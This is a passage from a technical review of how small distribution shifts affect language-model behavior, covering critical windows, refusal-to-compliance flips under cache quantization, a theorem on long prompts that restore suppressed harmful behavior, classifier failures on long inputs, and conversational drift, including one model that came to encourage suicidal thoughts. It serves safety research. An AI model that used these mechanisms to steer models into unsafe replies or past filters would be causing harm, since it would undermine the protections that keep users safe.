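The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points. Most of this came from which tokens it chose, because committing to the base model's own top token added only 1.5 points. The inserted tokens made up about 4% of the text, or roughly 250 tokens in an average solution of 6,217. Although the base model wrote the rest, the insertions made the solutions nearly twice as long as those it wrote alone.

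All these experiments measured accuracy in mathematics. They show that reinforcement learning can work through a small share of tokens, but not that it changes refusals or harmful advice the same way.

### Critical windows

A few tokens can determine whether a reply shows a behavior if replies with the behavior soon stop resembling replies without it. Li, Karan and Chen (2025) developed a general theory of this in *Blink of an eye*. They use the term "critical window" for the stretch of text in which a property of the final output is decided.

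The basic experiment is to take a finished reply with some property, keep only its first n tokens, and have the model write new endings. If the resulting replies nearly always have the property, the first n tokens had already determined it. If they have it no more often than replies written from scratch, later tokens determined it.

The theory uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest possible difference in the probability of any event. Let A be a group of replies, such as harmful ones, within a larger group B. Suppose that after n tokens, two conditions hold:

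- The total variation between the openings of A and those of B is at most ε.
- The total variation between the openings of B and those of all replies outside B is at least 1 − ε².

Then, if a member of A is cut at that point and resampled, the resulting replies are within ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2) of B in total variation, where W is the odds that a reply falls outside B. In other words, the text before the cut commits the reply to B but not yet to A. If B contains all replies and ε is 0.01, the rate of any behavior differs by at most 1.7 percentage points between resampled replies and replies sampled from scratch. The critical window is the stretch over which this changes and resampling starts to return members of A.

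Li and colleagues consider a model in which harmful and safe replies are identical up to some token and have almost no text in common k tokens later. The window is then k tokens long, regardless of the reply's length. If safe replies always begin with a refusal, the window is at the very start. Li and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning on replies that begin badly and then correct themselves would make the two groups overlap more, so a bad opening would no longer determine the rest of the reply.

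Some windows are long. In another of their examples, a strong problem solver takes a step in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The number of steps needed to tell them apart is proportional to 1/Δ² and does not depend on the length of the solution. With Δ = 0.25, each step provides 0.55 nats of evidence on average, so accumulating 5 nats takes about nine steps. With Δ = 0.05, each step provides only 0.02 nats on average, so the same evidence takes 250 steps, more than many replies contain. The theory therefore covers both gradual accumulation and branching, so researchers have to measure how quickly the groups separate.

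Li and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion weights on seven reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. For 400 questions from each benchmark, they cut the model's original reply at various fractions of its length and generated 100 new endings from each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points between neighboring cuts. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, this happened in 42% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen2.5. Replies with a critical window were also correct less often, which fits the idea that a single misstep can lead to a wrong answer. Because the cuts were made at fractions of the reply, a jump locates the change within a stretch of text, not at one token. Most replies had no jump, either because the answer emerged gradually or because the question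 had largely determined it.

### One branch token in 300

Suppose that replies have 300 tokens and that the first token has two possible values, one that commits the model to a behavior and one that rules it out. If a change to the model raises the probability of the value that commits it to the behavior from 0.1% to 30% and leaves all later next-token distributions unchanged, the behavior's rate also rises from 0.1% to 30%.

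| Measure | At the branch token | Average over 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of replies with the behavior, nats | +5.70 | +0.019 |
| Log-probability of all other replies, nats | −0.36 | −0.0012 |
| KL(new ‖ old), nats | 1.46 | 0.0049 |
| KL(old ‖ new), nats | 0.35 | 0.0012 |
| JS divergence, nats | 0.114 | 0.0004 |
| Total variation | 0.299 | 0.0010 |

The averages would be easy to overlook, but the largest change in each reply would reveal the branch immediately.

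Some common measurements would not detect the change even at the branch token. Greedy decoding gives the same reply before and after, because the other token still has a probability of 70%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.7 also keeps only that token, so a JS divergence computed after this cutoff would be zero. Meng and colleagues used this cutoff for their main figures, but repeated the measurement on approximately complete distributions and found similar sparsity. In their data, a token rarely became the top choice from a starting probability below 1%, so an increase as large as the one here may be unusual for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

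### Compression as an unintended change

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Compression slightly changes nearly every next-token distribution, even though, unlike training, it is not meant to change what the model writes.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often these disturbances change the model's most probable token. The study covered 802 copies of 19 open models, altered in nine ways, including several forms of quantization and pruning, the removal of whole layers, and random noise. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text and measured the flip rate, which is the share of positions where their most probable tokens differ. The text has to be fixed because, as *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of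 Large Language Models* (2026) notes, one different token changes the whole continuation, and later differences may then have nothing to do with compression.

Total variation predicted the flip rate best. The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. At an average total variation of 0.01, the top token therefore changes at about three positions in a 300-token text.

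KL divergence is harder to convert into flips. It grows with the square of the disturbance, while the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the disturbance, so flips are roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The constant of proportionality varied from 0.13 to 0.57 across combinations of model and text, mostly because reports give the divergence averaged over tokens, and the square root of that average can differ from the average of the square roots. Suppose that one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats at every token, and another has 0.16 nats at one token in 16 and none elsewhere. Both average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.025 for the second, so the second should have about a quarter as many flips. Mathematics solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain.

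KL divergence can mislead people who compare published figures. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two came from different models and texts, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong order in 10.8% of cases and total variation in 1.3%. When both came from the same model and text, KL divergence was wrong in only 0.2% of cases.

Felicio also wrote down predictions before collecting new data. On code, which the main study had not included, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. Three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of those models. In a second test, on three new models, the ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and slightly below the predicted range for Granite. With two-bit weights, at least 94% of top tokens changed, and the square-root rule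 failed completely.

The flip rate is also a poor guide to the consequences of the changes. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Across the study, compression narrowed the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it widened it, as random noise would. Random shifts tend to cancel over a long reply, but compression could still favor compliance over refusal, because the symmetry is in which token gains, not in which behavior gains. The relation between total variation and flips may not hold for fine-tuning, which Felicio did not test. In the example with one branch token, the average total variation is 0.001 and no top token changes.

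*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) provides some evidence on how refusals change under four-bit compression of the cache in which a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. For harmful requests that the model refused without compression but answered with it, the researchers recorded the first token at which the two replies differed.

| Model | Replies that changed from refusal to compliance | First difference at token 1 | At tokens 2–10 | Later |
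|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 465 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 8% | 74% | 18% |

The Qwen result fits the idea that the first token determines whether the model refuses. In Mistral, the median first difference came at token 6 and the latest at token 31. The first difference is only the earliest point at which the outcome could have changed, so the deciding token may come later. The counts also leave out replies that remained refusals. If most of those also began with a different token, the opening would matter less than the table suggests.

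## Long prompts that bring back a suppressed behavior

Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compression, a prompt can change a model's behavior without altering the model, because every next-token distribution depends on the text so far. If each sentence of a long prompt makes harmful behavior a little more probable, together they could bring back behavior that safety training had made very rare. The shifts then add up before the model writes its first token, so even a one-word reply can show the full effect.

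Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) formalized this idea in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness, and rates a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt of modest length can bring this average close to that of an ill-behaved model, however well the original model behaves without the prompt.

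### The model as a mixture

The framework describes the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components,

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text),

where P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. It is as if the model picked P₋ with probability α or P₊ otherwise, then used that component to write the whole text. Safety training makes α small.

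The prompt gives evidence about which component is at work. The probability of a prompt followed by a reply is α × P₋(prompt) × P₋(reply | prompt), plus the matching term for P₊. Dividing by the probability of the prompt gives Bayes' rule:

P(reply | prompt) = w × P₋(reply | prompt) + (1 − w) × P₊(reply | prompt), where

w / (1 − w) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt).

The prompt changes the weight of P₋ from α to w and leaves both components unchanged. Each sentence adds its own log-ratio to the log-odds, as each toss did for the two coins. Suppose α is one in a million and every sentence's log-probability is exactly one nat higher under P₋ than under P₊.

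| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 18 | 98.5% |

For the first ten sentences almost nothing seems to happen, and the next eight complete the change.

### The length of the prompt

The theorem also requires assumptions about the components. P₋ must behave badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Text drawn from P₋ must have a higher log-probability under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β nats per sentence on average, however much text came before. Finally, the total log-ratio over n sentences must have a variance below nσ², so that few texts provide much less evidence than average.

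Under these assumptions, text drawn from P₋ brings the model's average score below γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that its length in sentences exceeds both

(2/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] and 4σ²/(β²δ).

In the first expression, ln(1/α) is the evidence needed to overcome the small starting weight, and the other two logarithms are the extra evidence needed to get within ε of γ. A text at least as long as the second expression provides at least half the expected evidence with probability 1 − δ. The first expression includes a factor of 2 because the text may provide only that half.

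With α at one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first expression is 2 × (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4), or about 35 sentences. Making α a million times smaller adds only about 28 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. A simpler theorem by Wolf and colleagues halves the required length, to about 18 sentences here, but guarantees only that at least one suitable prompt exists.

The second expression depends on the ratio of σ to β, which Wolf and colleagues estimate to be between 0.35 and 1. With δ at 10%, the expression gives 5 to 40 sentences. At the top of that range, the variance would raise the answer in the example from 35 sentences to 40.

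### Measurements on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model, so they used the unmodified chat version in place of P₊ and a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly in place of P₋. For agreeableness, one behavior they studied, they estimated β at 20 nats and σ² at 50. They compared the models on eight-token continuations, so β comes to about 2.5 nats per token, which is not a slight shift. With these values and δ at 10%, the theorem requires five sentences, a length set by the variance term.

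They also measured how the chat model's behavior changed as the amount of ill-behaved text in its context grew. Its distribution moved toward that of the ill-behaved copy, and a fitted curve put the turning point, ln(1/α)/β, at about three sentences. The model's replies turned bad after a similar amount of ill-behaved text. A standard prompt asking for good behavior delayed the change by about one sentence. They classified each reply only by its first sentence, so some replies they counted as bad may have improved later.

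β was 1 to 2 nats for the pretrained version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. That is about a fifth of the chat model's value by the same method. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training lowers α but raises β, making bad behavior rarer but easier to bring back. The turning point depends on ln(1/α)/β, so a fivefold rise in β would cancel a fall in α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

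The two tests on the chat model used ill-behaved text in different formats. In the test that gave β = 20, the model kept behaving well throughout, which is why it could stand in for P₊. In the other test, it came to resemble the ill-behaved copy. The model's response therefore depends on more than the amount of ill-behaved text, and one pair of values for α and β probably doesn't describe both cases.

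### Whether a real model is such a mixture

Any distribution over texts can be split into two components, and the formula for w then follows. Whether a model contains a component with the properties the theorem requires is an open question. One of those properties, bad behavior after every prompt, is hard to meet. Su and colleagues' models would not meet it, because they expressed a malicious trait only after a trigger phrase.

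Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter version of the idea. If a model treats the examples in its context as interchangeable draws from an unknown source, and learns about that source by Bayes' rule, its predictions should stay the same on average as it reads further examples drawn from those predictions. They found violations of this condition in three experiments and concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. This is strong evidence against a mixture of simple sources that produce independent examples, but weaker evidence against Wolf and colleagues' mixture, in which each sentence may depend on the ones before it.

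A model might still behave approximately as the formula predicts. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian curve to how seven models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, responded to increasing numbers of examples. The curve's average relative error was 0.163, and three non-Bayesian curves fit about as well, with errors of 0.160 to 0.168, so Arora and colleagues call the Bayesian account compatible with the data but unproven. Under that account, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe behaviors a lower starting weight than the base version did, but enough examples still brought them back.

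Personas also seem to vary by degrees. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models, with up to 70 billion weights, as they played as many as 275 roles. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, and 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation. A mixture of two components does not easily describe a model that is partly out of character, although a mixture of many could come closer.

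### Evidence that weakens with length

The theorem's logarithmic dependence on α relies on every sentence adding at least β nats. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that. They worked with three open models of seven to nine billion weights and varied the number of examples of a persona in the context, up to 128. The log-odds of answering as the persona would were

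starting log-odds + c × N^r,

where N is the number of examples and the fitted exponent r is below one, so each example added less than the one before. The switch could still be sudden. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions of when the persona would become more likely than not had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed switching points.

Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt can still succeed if the evidence per sentence shrinks in this way, but it has to be longer. If n sentences provide √n nats in total, for example, the simpler theorem's 17.5 nats would take about 306 sentences instead of 18, and making α a million times smaller would add about 675 sentences instead of 14. Extreme rarity would therefore protect a model much better than it does when β is constant.

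### Removing the component or adding a filter

The theorem requires α to be positive, and training could make α zero without making any particular harmful text impossible. By the definition of the mixture, the model gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. If α is one in a million, P₋ can predict a text better than the model by at most 13.8 nats in total, however long the text is. The model must therefore eventually predict ill-behaved text almost as well as P₋ does, so assuming that α is positive already assumes much of the theorem's conclusion. If the model's predictions stayed worse than P₋'s by even 0.01 nats per sentence indefinitely, α would have to be zero.

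A real model can read only a limited amount of text, so α could be positive but too small to matter. If a model could read 1,000 sentences and its predictions were worse by an average of one nat per sentence over that length, α could be no larger than e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem would then require about 2,000 sentences, twice the model's limit.

Experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that removing a component is harder in larger models. They trained small models of different sizes on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one. Once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models, nearly all the fitted weight moved abruptly to that source.

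An outside filter can block harmful text even if the model would readily produce it. The theorem covers only the model's own distribution. Wolf and colleagues extend the simpler version to a system that draws n replies and delivers the best-behaved one, which adds ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt length, or about seven for 1,000 replies and β = 1. They give no similar result for a separate classifier that blocks prompts or replies.

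Such classifiers have trouble with long texts too. In tests for *LongGuard* (2026), they caught 76% of unsafe inputs at about 250 tokens but 25% at 32,000 tokens when the added text was harmless. When the unsafe text was repeated instead, the share fell only from about 85% to about two thirds. The second result is more relevant to the theorem, which concerns prompts that consist entirely of ill-behaved text.

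### Ordinary conversations

A prompt that changes a model's behavior can exist even if users rarely write one. For text drawn from the well-behaved component P₊, the average of P₋(text)/P₊(text) is at most one at any length. By a standard inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches one million is therefore at most one in a million. So if α is one in a million, such text has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising w to one half.

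In a conversation, the model's own replies are also part of the context, and good replies are evidence for P₊. Wolf and colleagues prove that this increases the amount of ill-behaved text needed to bring back the suppressed behavior. With their estimates for Llama 2, each well-behaved sentence could cancel up to about 1.5 ill-behaved ones. By the same reasoning, one bad reply would make further bad replies more likely.

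Innocent conversations can also change a model's behavior, even though real users do not write text drawn from either component. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other bounded tasks kept models close to the default assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable.

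*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured larger changes in 2025's frontier models. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions after reading political texts. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the models' choices of action kept changing as conversations grew longer. Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to arguments rather than failures of safety training.

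### Drift in newer models

Some researchers think models drift as a conversation grows because they pay less attention to their original instructions, an explanation described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). But length alone has no consistent effect on refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding made some models refuse more often and others less often.

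Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real coding sessions in *ContextEcho* to separate the effects of length and content. At various points in a session, they asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it preferred, and compared its answers with those it gave after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual assistant style, in which the model disclaims personal preferences. When the researchers tested one long session on 23 models, the real content changed the average score by at least 0.30 points for 17 of them. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the details of a particular session mattered little.

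Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. *Drift No More?* (2025) likewise found that drift in conversations settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. If the evidence keeps favoring one component of a two-component mixture, the mixture levels off only when that component has nearly all the weight. A change that stays partial therefore suggests that the evidence is mixed or soon weakens.

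The size of the drift in Ding and colleagues' study is uncertain, because the five judges they compared disagreed even about its average direction. The ranking of models was more stable. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. These scores measure drift in conversational style, not how easily a long context could bring back harmful behavior.

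In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured harmful behavior with the same kind of broad questions used in research on emergent misalignment. They kept the harmful text in the context fixed and varied only its presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with one presentation and 30 to 32 percentage points more often with another. Several other frontier and open models showed no difference. How many nats a harmful sentence contributes therefore depends on its presentation and on the model, and a value of β measured in one setting may not apply in another.

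## What temperature does to a token and to a whole reply

Temperature changes how the software samples from the model's distribution, whereas a long prompt changes the text the model is given. A calculation from statistical physics shows that slightly raising a temperature applied to whole replies can make an unusual kind of reply the usual one. Language models apply temperature to single tokens instead, so the calculation does not directly describe them, even though a slight increase at every token might seem to add up to the same effect.

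### Probability against number

Suppose that a class of replies, each n tokens long, contains e^(ns) replies with a probability of e^(−nu) each. Here u is the surprise per token, and s measures how fast the number of replies grows with length. The class has a total probability of e^(n(s − u)). A whole-reply temperature raises the probability of each reply to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. The number of replies stays the same, so before rescaling the class has a weight of

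e^(n(s − u/T)).

Raising T reduces the penalty for surprise, which helps classes with many improbable replies at the expense of classes with a few probable ones.

Take replies of 100 tokens and two classes. Class A has s = u = 0.5, and at T = 1 it has nearly all the probability. Class B has s = 1.0 and u = 1.1, for a total of e⁻¹⁰. Any reply in B is less probable than any reply in A by a factor of e⁶⁰, but B has e⁵⁰ times as many replies. The log-odds of B against A are

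100 × (0.5 − 0.6/T).

| Whole-reply temperature | Log-odds of B, nats | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 1.1 | −4.5 | 1% |
| 1.15 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.25 | +2 | 88% |
| 1.3 | +3.8 | 98% |

The two classes are equally likely at T = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, whatever the length of the reply, but the switch to B is sharper for longer replies. At 1,000 tokens, about one reply in 2.8 billion would be in B at T = 1.15, and all but one in 500 million would be in B at T = 1.25. With infinitely long replies, the share in B would jump at T = 1.2, which physicists call a phase transition.

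Real models have far more than two classes of reply, but the competition is the same. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, show that applying temperature to whole replies produces the distribution that maximizes entropy plus 1/T times the average log-probability. The entropy term grows as probability spreads over more replies, while the log-probability term grows as it concentrates on the model's most likely replies.

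### What ordinary sampling does instead

The sharp switch under whole-reply temperature does not automatically carry over to ordinary sampling, which applies the temperature to each next-token distribution and renormalizes it before the model has computed anything about later tokens. Suppose the first token determines whether a reply belongs to A or B. At that token, the log-odds of B are −10 at T = 1 and −10/1.25 = −8 at T = 1.25. The share of B rises from 0.005% to about 0.03%, compared with 88% under the whole-reply temperature. If the first token has just two possible values, B cannot reach one half at any temperature, because dividing a negative number by T leaves it negative.

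Per-token temperature differs from whole-reply temperature because it rescales the probabilities at every token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that ordinary sampling raises the probability of a reply to the power 1/T and then divides it by a separate factor for each token. Each factor is the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible next tokens, so it depends on the text so far. A whole-reply temperature also raises the probability to the power 1/T, but divides the result by the same constant for every reply.

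If a model chooses evenly among m tokens, the factor is m^(1 − 1/T). Suppose that at every token after the first, the model has the equivalent of about 1.6 (e^0.5) equally likely options in A and about 2.7 (e) in B. At T = 1.25, the factors are e^0.1 per token in A and e^0.2 in B.

| At T = 1.25 | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight under a whole-reply temperature | e¹⁰ | e¹² |
| Product of the factors over 100 tokens | e¹⁰ | e²⁰ |
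| Weight under ordinary sampling | 1 | e⁻⁸ |

To sample from the whole-reply distribution one token at a time, the software would have to multiply each token's p^(1/T) by what *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) calls a continuation factor. This factor is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations after that token, each raised to the power 1/T. In the example, it is e¹⁰ for the token that opens A and e²⁰ for the token that opens B, which raises the log-odds of B over A from −8 to +2. Ordinary sampling omits this factor, so the two methods agree only if the factor is the same for every possible next token.

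Applying temperature to whole replies would rarely affect a refusal and an answer equally. If a stock refusal has an entropy of 0.2 nats per token, a detailed answer has 0.6, and the model chooses evenly among its options at each token, a whole-reply temperature of 1.25 would favor the answer by an extra 8 nats over 100 tokens. Ordinary sampling, which applies temperature to each token separately, would not add this advantage.

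Below T = 1, whole-reply temperature and ordinary per-token temperature can move a probability in opposite directions. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with two-token replies, in which "ab" has a weight of 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. At T = 1, 44% of replies start with "a". A whole-reply temperature of 0.5 squares the weight of each reply, which gives "a" 0.16 against 0.125 for "b" and raises its share to 56%. Ordinary sampling at the same temperature squares the total weight for each first token, which gives "a" 0.16 against 0.25 and lowers its share to 39%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the total variation distance between the two methods' distributions can come arbitrarily close to its maximum with only two tokens.

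### How large the gap is in practice

Kempton and Burrell used Llama 2 7B at T = 0.86 to compare the relative weights that the two methods give to pairs of 100-token texts. In half of the pairs, the relative weights differed by a factor of at least 392. A modest change in temperature therefore produced a gap of about 6 nats, or 0.06 nats per token. The gap shrinks when next-token entropy is low, because the per-token factors are then close to one.

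Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found a much smaller gap in a version of Llama 2 7B trained on human preferences. They sampled 2,000 replies with each of several ordinary methods, then corrected the samples toward the whole-reply distribution using a procedure that accepts or rejects replies. It accepted over 95% of the replies for every method, so they concluded that ordinary sampling approximates that distribution well. Low entropy may explain part of this result.

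But the acceptance rate can also be high when the sample is missing a class of replies. In the example with A and B, ordinary sampling at T = 1.25 produces a B reply about once in 3,000 attempts, so a sample of 2,000 would contain none about half the time. The procedure would then accept every reply in the sample, although B should make up 88% of replies.

Software could in principle sample directly from the whole-reply distribution, but computing the rescaling constant would require summing over all possible replies. Karan and Du avoid this by repeatedly cutting a draft at a random position, rewriting the rest, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to the ratio of the probabilities. With enough repetitions, this converges to the right distribution. But a draft in class A can become one in class B only if the cut falls on the first of its 100 tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore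 cut more often where the model's entropy jumps, which they found to be a useful sign of a decision point. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of repetitions needed with this method depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens.

According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), practical samplers of this kind still fail to reach the whole-reply distribution with a realistic amount of computation. So even software built to apply temperature to whole replies might not produce the switch that the calculation predicts.

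### Abrupt changes in generated text

Ordinary temperature can still change long texts abruptly, because in each next-token distribution, too, many unlikely options can together have substantial probability. Suppose at every step one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and 50,000 out-of-place tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising T from 1 to 1.25 increases their combined share to 3.4%. The chance that a 100-token text contains at least one of them rises from 10% to 97%. Each one also becomes part of the context and may make the next tokens worse. These effects accumulate, but they produce gibberish rather than a different coherent behavior.

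The best-known evidence for a phase transition dates from 2024, when Nakaishi and colleagues first posted their study of the small Pythia models. They labeled each word in the generated texts with its part of speech and measured how strongly proper nouns at different positions were correlated. At T = 0.4, the correlation leveled off above zero however far apart the words were, because the texts repeated themselves. At T = 1, it fell as a power of the distance, as it does in human writing, and at T = 1.6 it fell faster. They also added up the correlations over all pairs of positions and divided by the length of the text. This quantity kept growing in proportion to length below about T = 1 but stopped growing above that temperature. Physicists look for this kind of change in how a quantity grows with size because a true phase transition exists only in the limit of infinite size.

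The pattern also appeared in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights and in small models of five other languages. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language itself lies near a critical point, partly because the models predicted human text best near T = 1. That part of the argument is weak because training minimizes prediction loss at exactly T = 1, so any well-trained model should predict best there.

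In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for transitions without choosing a property of the text in advance. At each temperature, they estimated how well an ideal classifier could tell whether a text was generated slightly above or below that temperature. For one prompt, using a Pythia model with 70 million weights and ten-token outputs, the estimate peaked near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. They interpret the peaks as boundaries between frozen, coherent and disordered text.

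A peak marks the temperature at which the distribution changes fastest, but gradual changes have such a temperature too, so a peak alone does not show that the change is abrupt. The lower peak could come from a single near-tie between two tokens. If they are 0.05 nats apart, the less likely token's probability rises from 0.7% at T = 0.01 to 27% at T = 0.05. Ten-token outputs also cannot show whether the change becomes sharper as outputs get longer.

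They also recorded each text's surprise under the model at T = 1 and found that the average sometimes fell as they raised the per-token temperature. Raising a whole-reply temperature can never lower this average, because the average then rises with T at a rate proportional to the variance of the surprise, which cannot be negative.

Later work on newer and larger models confirmed that text changes character with temperature, but the studies place the change at different temperatures. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, generated 1,024 tokens at a time with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights. At every size, the trend in a measure based on the similarity between token vectors changed near T = 1.2, and above that temperature the text was nonsense. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) puts the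 transition at about 0.8 across several models and reports that, between T = 0.7 and T = 1, correlations in the text fall as a power of distance. The estimates may differ because the studies measured different quantities, but the difference makes a single critical temperature hard to defend.

In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied temperature without a neural network. They built artificial languages from fixed trees of grammar rules, computed the exact next-token probabilities, and sampled sequences of up to 1,024 tokens at various temperatures. Correlations between tokens fell as a power of distance at every temperature they tested, and the strength of the correlations changed smoothly with temperature.

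The tree produces a power law because correlation decays exponentially with the number of branches between two tokens, and that number grows only with the logarithm of their distance in the text. A power law alone is therefore poor evidence of a critical temperature. The leveling-off that Nakaishi and colleagues found at low temperatures is stronger evidence, since the artificial languages never showed it. Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in actual language models and describe the question as still debated.

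None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. Nakaishi and colleagues point out that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even at low temperatures, and suggest that repetition may begin only in outputs longer than practical tasks require. The studies measured repetition and coherence, so they don't show whether a change in temperature can abruptly replace one coherent behavior with another.

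Temperature could also matter by changing how often a few tokens settle the outcome. Li and colleagues varied it in their resampling experiments on critical windows, the short stretches of text where this happens. Such windows cannot exist at T = 0, where the model has only one reply, or at infinite temperature, where every token is random. Between these extremes, the three models they tested showed no clear common trend in how often windows occurred or how large they were.

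### Why aligned models respond less

An aligned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and aligned models by their branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. It can be read as the effective number of next tokens the model chooses among. In the earlier example, the branching factor is 1.6 for class A and 2.7 for class B.

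Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall and, in some cases, from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Halving it removes 0.69 nats of entropy per token. Over 100 tokens, that cuts the effective number of replies by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Temperature has less effect when fewer tokens are plausible. If the top token has a probability of 70% and one alternative has the rest, lowering T from 1 to 0.6 raises the top token to 80%. The same change raises a top token at 98% only to 99.8%. Yang and colleagues tested how temperature affects accuracy on science and mathematics questions.

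| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1, p = 1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

Alignment reduced the loss at both sizes, but the small aligned model lost about as much as the large base model. So the aligned models' insensitivity also depends on size, and Yang and colleagues overstate it when they summarize the losses as under 10%.

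Accuracy also reflects what a model usually writes, so average accuracy can barely change while a rare behavior becomes much more common. This can happen even when the branching factor is low. Suppose an opening token has a probability of 0.01% and a single alternative has the rest. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 increases the rare token's probability to about 0.2%, a factor of about 21, although the model still almost always chooses the alternative. If the rare token commits the model to a behavior, that behavior also becomes about 21 times as common.

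The opening is also where temperature can usually change the most, because the branching factor tends to fall as a reply gets longer. This happens in base models too, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a reply with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. The decline therefore seems to come largely from the model conditioning on its own text. Alignment lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

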